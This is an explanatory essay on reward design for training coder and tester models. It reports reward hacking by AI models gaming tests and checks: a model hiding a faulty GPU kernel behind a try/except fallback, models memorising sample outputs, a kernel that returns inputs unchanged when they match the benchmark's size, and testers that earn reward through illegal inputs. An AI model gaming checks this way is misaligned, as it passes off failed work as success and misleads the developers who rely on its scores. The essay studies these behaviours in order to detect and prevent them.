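*Kevin* (2025) describes the clearest recorded case. Its model, also called Kevin, was trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The model put a faulty kernel in a `try` block and called the standard PyTorch version if the kernel failed. The output was then correct, so the model earned a reward without writing a working kernel. The developers then gave zero reward to any kernel containing `try` or `except`.

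That rule is easy to enforce but would be too broad for general programming, where some handlers are legitimate. For example, a contest program may read lines until an error signals the end of the input. *MusaCoder* (2026) uses a more specific rule for GPU kernels, rewarding speed only if the kernel compiles, passes the correctness checks and doesn't fall back on forbidden PyTorch functions. A similar rule for handlers would penalise only those that hide a failure.

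In X-Coder, Wu and colleagues examined 700 programs from a model after reinforcement learning and found attempts to cheat in 60 of them. Fifty-six contained memorised sample inputs and outputs, and the other four returned a constant or a similar guess. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test. Neither category involves handlers, which is weak evidence that handlers aren't a common form of cheating when tests have expected outputs. However, a handler in an otherwise honest program might not have been counted as cheating.

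Programmers have complained about exception handlers in models' code more generally. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that models seem "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed their reinforcement learning, though he admitted he didn't know what the companies do in it. The forum post *beware llms pathological guardrailing* argues that training against crashes and failed tests causes the habit. Its example is a function that returns 0 when a database query fails, which makes a failure indistinguishable from a real zero in the rest of the program. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, lists swallowed errors and overly broad handlers among the typical faults.

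AI agents also sometimes include too little error handling. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 945 build files, which control how software is compiled and packaged, in code changes proposed by AI agents, and found that missing error handling was one of the main problems the agents introduced. Build files are very different from the functions that people complain about, so both observations could be true. None of these sources traces excessive error handling to invalid tests, and ordinary tests could also produce it.

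### The case for testing bad input

Real software has to cope with mistyped numbers, damaged files, and unexpected data sent deliberately by attackers. A coder that practises only on legal inputs might never learn to write programs that check their input. Fuzzing looks for inputs that make programs break, and Huang and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for ACE. Their opening example is a program that relies on a false assumption about the shape of a network. An ordinary test misses the mistake, but an adversarial one makes the program crash.

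Coders also learn bad habits from tests that cover too little. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a task to write a fast version of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The benchmark's inputs contained only positive numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned inputs of the expected size unchanged and computed ReLU properly for all others. The benchmark recorded it as 374 times faster than the standard version. Negative numbers are legal inputs to ReLU, so the remedy here is to test the whole input domain, which doesn't require invalid inputs.

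T2 is a poor test of robustness because it rewards the wrong programs. C fails it, even though C is the only one of the three that deliberately rejects k = 0. B passes by returning 7, a meaningless value that looks like an answer. A fair test of how a program handles bad input has to compare the program's behaviour with a stated one.

If the problem statement also said that the function must raise a `ValueError` when k is out of range, the specification would cover k = 0, and a test could require the error.

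| Program | T2 expecting 7 | T2 expecting a `ValueError` |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | passes | fails |
| A | fails | fails, since it raises an `IndexError` |
| B | passes | fails |
| C | fails | passes |
| E (B with a handler) | passes | fails |

C now gets the correct reward, and a blanket handler no longer helps. The reference fails because it was written for the original problem, so it needs a guard too.

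Code-A1 discards tests whose correct result is an error, and would need further changes to use them. Its tests can only compare a return value with an expected one, a restriction that Wang and colleagues list among the system's limitations. Tests would have to be able to specify an expected error, and the sandbox would have to check for that error instead of treating every error as a failure.

A developer could use a validator to create many problems of this kind. The validator already contains the rules for legal inputs, so the developer could take some training problems, add a sentence requiring a `ValueError` for inputs that break those rules, and put the same checks in the reference solution. The coder would then practise handling bad input where the problem requires it, and would have no reason to add checks elsewhere.

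Some programs have to cope with any input, even if nobody writes that requirement down. Examples include a program that opens image files from the internet and the programs that Gross and colleagues tested through their graphical interfaces. Tests that check only for crashes are fair for such programs. The programming problems in these training sets are different because their statements guarantee valid input.

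### When the documentation is silent

Much ordinary code comes with neither a promise about its inputs nor a stated error for invalid ones. Suppose a function's only description is "return the k-th smallest element". For k = 0, it could reasonably raise an error, return Python's `None`, or rely on the caller to keep k in range. Adding a `ValueError` for k = 0 to the description would make a test for that error fair, but someone has to decide that the function should raise it.

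The surrounding code sometimes shows whether k = 0 can occur. If every caller calculates k from the length of a non-empty list, it can't, just as a second address book couldn't occur in the real address-book program. If k comes from a web form, it can. A tester would have to read the callers to find out, but the systems described so far show it only the problem and sometimes the program.

A more tolerant test could accept any returned value or promptly raised error and reject only indefensible outcomes, such as an endless loop or a deleted file. C would then no longer be penalized for raising an error. But the test would also accept B's meaningless 7, which could do more damage than a crash if another part of the program relied on that value.

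*The Coming Loop* (2026) observes that models tend to respond to each failure by adding a local defence. It argues that where a system depends on certain rules always holding, programmers should make the bad case impossible to write. For the k-th smallest element, the function could accept only a position object that other code has already checked against the list. A test with k = 0 then couldn't reach the function, so C's guard and E's handler would both be unnecessary.

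## Pricing rejected tests and watching for drift

When a check rejects a test, the training software can drop the test from training, give the tester a reward of zero, or penalize it. This choice affects how many illegal inputs the tester tries, and so how soon it finds one that the check misses.

Suppose the tester answers a prompt eight times, with one test each time, and a validator rejects two of the tests. If the software removes those two, GRPO compares only the other six, and nothing makes the rejected inputs less likely next time. The same is true of the inputs that ACE (Huang et al.) discards. If the two tests instead stay in the group with a reward of zero and the other six earn 0.55 each, the rejected tests each get an advantage of −1.7. A reward of zero therefore already discourages invalid tests, as long as some other test in the group earns more.

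### Attempts that cost nothing

Removing rejected tests without penalizing the tester does the most harm when the tester can write as many tests as it likes. Suppose a check catches 90% of illegal inputs, and the coder's program fails on 60% of those that get through. Each illegal input then has a 6% chance of success. If the tester needs only one success, it has a 52% chance of getting it in 12 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 50.

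UTRL is partly open to this. Rejected tests lower only the validity reward, which makes up 15% of the total. On the same assumptions, a tester that submits fifty illegal inputs, five of which get through on average, would earn about 0.83, compared with 0.15 for one that submits twelve legal tests that catch nothing. Lee and colleagues describe a minimum number of tests but no maximum, so the main limit would be the length of the tester's answer. Submitting many tests would help less than this calculation suggests, because real attempts on one problem resemble each other.

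Code-A1 requires exactly five tests per answer, partly to discourage what Wang and colleagues call "brute-force generation". This limits the number of attempts, but the pass rate still seems to cover only the tests that survive the check, so a set containing T2 and four crashing calls could earn more than a set of five legal tests. The remedy is to divide by all five tests and count each rejected test as one the program passed. The program's pass rate on the set with T2 is then 4/5, and that set earns 0.2 instead of 0.6.

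*Solvita* scores a round of attacks by both the share of all inputs that are valid and the share of valid inputs that break the program. It also counts the severity of the failures and penalizes code that doesn't compile. Suppose one round produces 100 inputs, only one of which is valid, and that one breaks the program. Another round produces ten inputs, all valid, and one breaks the program. With equal weights on the two rates, the rounds score almost the same, 0.505 and 0.55. Multiplying the rates would instead give 0.01 and 0.1, the share of all inputs that are valid and break the program.

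TCS avoids the problem by having the tester write one test per answer and giving it zero reward if the test conflicts with the reference. Xu and colleagues would prefer several tests per answer for efficiency, but they warn that the obvious rewards invite reward hacking, meaning ways of earning reward that defeat its purpose. Rewarding the number of correct tests lets the tester pad its answer with easy ones, while rewarding the share of correct tests lets it write very few, as UTRL's tester did without the minimum of 12. The drawback of writing tests singly is that each one takes 22–34% as much generated text as a whole program.

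*MIST-RL* (2026) has its tester write a sequence of tests and scores each in turn. A test that doesn't compile or run brings a large penalty and ends the sequence, so the tester also loses any reward from later tests. A test that runs but detects no new faulty version of the program brings a smaller penalty, which grows exponentially with the length of the sequence and so discourages writing many tests. But the large penalty applies only to tests that don't compile or run, so a test with an illegal input would avoid it if the program still returned a value.

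### What Codeforces charges

Codeforces scores human hackers differently. According to the formal contest rules posted by MikeMirzayanov, a successful hack earns 100 points and an unsuccessful one loses 50. If an input breaks the problem's constraints, the system notifies the contestant and ignores the attempt. The user djm03178 confirms in a later tutorial that an "Invalid input" verdict counts as neither a success nor a failure. In some other contests, hacking takes place after the round and brings no points or penalties.

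Codeforces deducts points from a contestant who tries to hack another's program with a legal input that the program handles correctly, but not from one who submits an illegal input. The deduction makes a hack worth trying only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of success, which discourages guessing. Illegal inputs need no penalty because the validator ensures they score no points, and trying one wastes time in a two-hour contest. Contestants must also lock their own solution to a problem, after which they can no longer correct it, before they can hack anyone else's.

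Copying these point values into a training loop would be a mistake. If a successful test earned 1 and an unsuccessful legal test lost 0.5, a legal test with a 10% chance of success would average −0.35, while a rejected input would score 0. A contestant who expects to lose points can stop hacking, but the tester has to write something, so it would score higher by writing inputs that the validator rejects.

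### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty for rejected tests discourages the tester from writing invalid inputs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes a precedent from fuzzing, CovRL-Fuzz, which rewards inputs that reach rarely executed parts of a program and penalises invalid ones.

The break-even model shows how large the penalty has to be. Let *c* be the penalty and *b* the false-reject rate, the share of in-domain tests that the check wrongly rejects. As before, *a* is the share of out-of-domain inputs that it wrongly accepts. If accepted tests earn *r*ᵢₙ and *r*ₒᵤₜ on average, the tester does better with in-domain tests when

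$$(1-b)\,r_{\text{in}} - b\,c \;>\; a\,r_{\text{out}} - (1-a)\,c$$

As long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, this means

$$c \;>\; \frac{a\,r_{\text{out}} - (1-b)\,r_{\text{in}}}{1-a-b}$$

With the earlier rewards of 0.8 for an accepted out-of-domain test and 0.55 for a legal one, and with *a* = 0.9, the penalty must exceed 0.17/0.1, or 1.7, if the check never rejects a legal test. That is about three times what a legal test earns. If the check rejects 5% of legal tests, the penalty must exceed 0.1975/0.05, or 3.95, because the tester is now penalized for some legal tests too.

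The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for other error rates. "None" means that no penalty is large enough.

| False-accept rate | No legal tests rejected | 5% rejected | 10% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.20 | none | none |
| 0.9 | 1.70 | 3.95 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Improving the check helps far more than raising the penalty. Lowering the false-accept rate from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the required penalty from 1.70 to 0.03. If the check rejects legal tests as often as illegal ones, no penalty can discourage illegal tests more than legal ones.

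Wrongly rejected tests also tend to cluster at the boundary of the input domain. Suppose one legal test in ten is a boundary test, like T4 with k equal to the length of the list, and the check rejects half of these but no other legal tests. The overall false-reject rate is only 5%, but with a penalty of 4, the average reward is about −1.7 for a boundary test and 0.55 for any other legal test. The penalty therefore makes the tester avoid the boundary more than it would with a strict validator alone.

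Gaps in the validator are a worse problem, because the penalty never applies to invalid tests that the validator accepts. For example, `is_valid` accepts lists containing NaN, so no penalty, however large, discourages them. Penalizing the invalid inputs that the validator catches also makes the ones it misses relatively more rewarding for the tester.

GRPO complicates the choice of penalty because it rescales the rewards in each group. If six tests earn the same positive reward and the validator rejects the other two, the rejected tests get an advantage of −1.7 whether the penalty is 0 or 10. The size matters only when the accepted tests earn different rewards, because a large penalty then shrinks the differences between their advantages. Suppose six accepted tests earn 0.5, a seventh finds a bug and earns 1, and the validator rejects the eighth. With a penalty of 0, the test that finds the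 bug gets an advantage of 2 and the other accepted tests get 0. With a penalty of 10, those advantages are 0.5 and 0.36.

| Penalty | Ordinary legal test | Test that finds a bug | Rejected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −2.6 |

With a penalty of 4, the tester mostly learns from the group to avoid rejection and learns little about which tests find bugs.

Penalties can work well when detection is exact. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, the only way a model can earn reward without solving its task is to tamper with a file, and comparing the file with the original always detects this. Increasing the penalty lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of reward hacking from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. The model hadn't trained on either. Illegal inputs have no comparable detector, except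 on problems with a reliable validator.

*Countdown-Code* also found that removing examples of hacking from the fine-tuning data used before reinforcement learning suppressed the behaviour without hurting performance on the real task. Code-A1 also fine-tunes its tester on example tests before reinforcement learning. Filtering those examples with a validator would be an easy precaution, but whether it would work as well for illegal inputs is untested.

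### Measures that would reveal drift

The tester's own reward can't be used to detect drift, because an illegal input that gets through raises it just as finding a real bug does. Measuring the reward on new problems doesn't help much. Lee and colleagues decided how long to train UTRL by measuring the tester's combined reward on 1,000 validation problems. This guards against memorising the training problems, but a tester that tends to write inputs like T2 on any problem would score well on the validation problems too.

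#### Illegal inputs among rewarded tests

The most direct measure of drift is the share of invalid inputs among the tests that earned adversarial reward. Measuring it requires handwritten validators for a sample of problems, kept out of the training loop. If the tester trained against these validators, it could learn their gaps, and the measured share would fall as a result. The share must be measured among rewarded tests because it can be far smaller among all accepted tests.

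As the coder improves, this share can rise even if the tester hasn't changed. Measuring the illegal share of everything the tester writes, including rejected tests, shows whether it has. If that second share is steady, the tester hasn't drifted yet, although its training signal is getting worse.

#### Correct solutions that fail

A second measure, which needs no validator, is how often solutions known to be correct, and not used in training, fail on the accepted tests. If illegal inputs make 60% of correct solutions fail, a failure rate of 6% suggests about 10% of accepted tests are illegal. As with a filter based on agreement, the solutions should include some with guards like program C's.

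Correct solutions can also fail because a problem has several right answers or the time limit is tight. Some solutions labelled correct may be wrong, in which case the tester has found a real bug. These causes usually produce some failures from the start of training, so a rising failure rate is stronger evidence of drift than a high but steady one. The rate can also rise because the tester has learned to write larger valid inputs that slow solutions can't handle in time. Reading a few dozen of the failed tests should show which cause is responsible.

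#### What the validator misses now

A validator's false-accept rate on random illegal inputs is a poor guide to its rate on the tester's inputs. `is_valid` would reject every random value of k outside the range, but it would still accept every list containing NaN from a tester that had learned to use it. To measure the rate on the tester's inputs, people label a sample of its latest output by hand and calculate the share of the illegal inputs in the sample that the validator accepted.

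The false-accept rate, the share of illegal inputs that the validator accepts, can rise because the tester has improved. Suppose an early sample of tests contains 100 illegal inputs and the validator accepts two of them. The tester then learns to avoid obvious violations, and a later sample of the same size contains only four illegal inputs, of which the validator again accepts two. The rate has risen from 2% to 50%, although no more illegal inputs are getting through. The rate therefore has to be reported with the number of accepted illegal inputs.

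#### Tester reward without coder progress

The easiest warning sign to check is a rise in the tester's reward while the coder's score on separate, trusted tests stays flat, because most training runs record both. It is also the least specific sign, because the same pattern can appear without drift. The coder may have reached the limit of its abilities, so that the tester keeps finding real bugs that the coder can't learn to fix. UTRL trains the two models in turns, so the coder's score can't change while the tester is training.

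Code-A1's reward formula can produce the same pattern. Once a problem has stored failures, the adversarial reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1)$$

where the two terms are the program's pass rates on old and new tests. If the coder goes from passing 20% of the old tests to passing 80%, the tester's total reward rises by 0.15 even if its new tests are no harder. A coder could make this gain by fixing a few old bugs that its benchmark doesn't cover.

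### An invented log

In the invented log below, half of the tester's reward is the share of its tests that the check accepts, and the other half is the share that the check accepts and the coder's program fails. The last column shows how often separate correct solutions fail accepted tests.

| Checkpoint | Tester's reward | Tests accepted | Accepted tests the coder fails | Coder's benchmark score | Accepted tests correct solutions fail |
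|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 60% | 31% | 40% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 70% | 24% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 80% | 29% | 47% | 18% |

The run looks healthy without the last column. The tester's reward rises steadily, and the check accepts more of its tests. The coder improves and fails fewer tests, and then the tester appears to catch up. The coder's score has nearly levelled off by the third checkpoint, but that often happens late in training.

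Subtracting the last column from the fourth leaves the failures caused by real bugs, if the coder's programs fail illegal tests about as often as the correct solutions do. These drop from about 30% of accepted tests to 18% and then 11%. By the third checkpoint, roughly three in five of the coder's recorded failures are false. If 60% of correct solutions fail on illegal inputs, about 30% of accepted tests are illegal.

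Before changing the training loop, a developer should read some of the tests that the correct solutions failed. If most of them use invalid inputs like k = 0, the validator needs repair. If most use legal inputs with several right answers, the tester is earning reward from false failures, and the output checker needs to be improved.

### What published runs report

No published run that trains a tester against a coder seems to report what share of rewarded tests have illegal inputs, or how often separate correct solutions fail the tests as training proceeds. UTRL comes closest. It plots how many tests the tester writes and what share of them the reference solution passes. The reference solution fails more than half of the tests without the validity reward and fewer than 35% with it, but these figures don't show how many inputs were illegal.

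Xu and colleagues plot the average reward for TCS's tests at each step, a measure with the same limitation. ACE's graph shows the coder's accuracy over successive rounds, which is half of the comparison between coder and tester. In *CodeHacker*, experts checked directly whether 600 hacks were legal, but only once and not during a training run.

UTRL offers some evidence that its tester really improved. The tester's reward rose in the second round of training, and Lee and colleagues then used its tests to choose among programs from four models. These tests led to better choices than the first-round tests did. If the extra reward had come mainly from illegal inputs that fail correct and faulty programs alike, the tests should have become no better at picking correct programs. The result doesn't rule out a smaller rise in illegal inputs.
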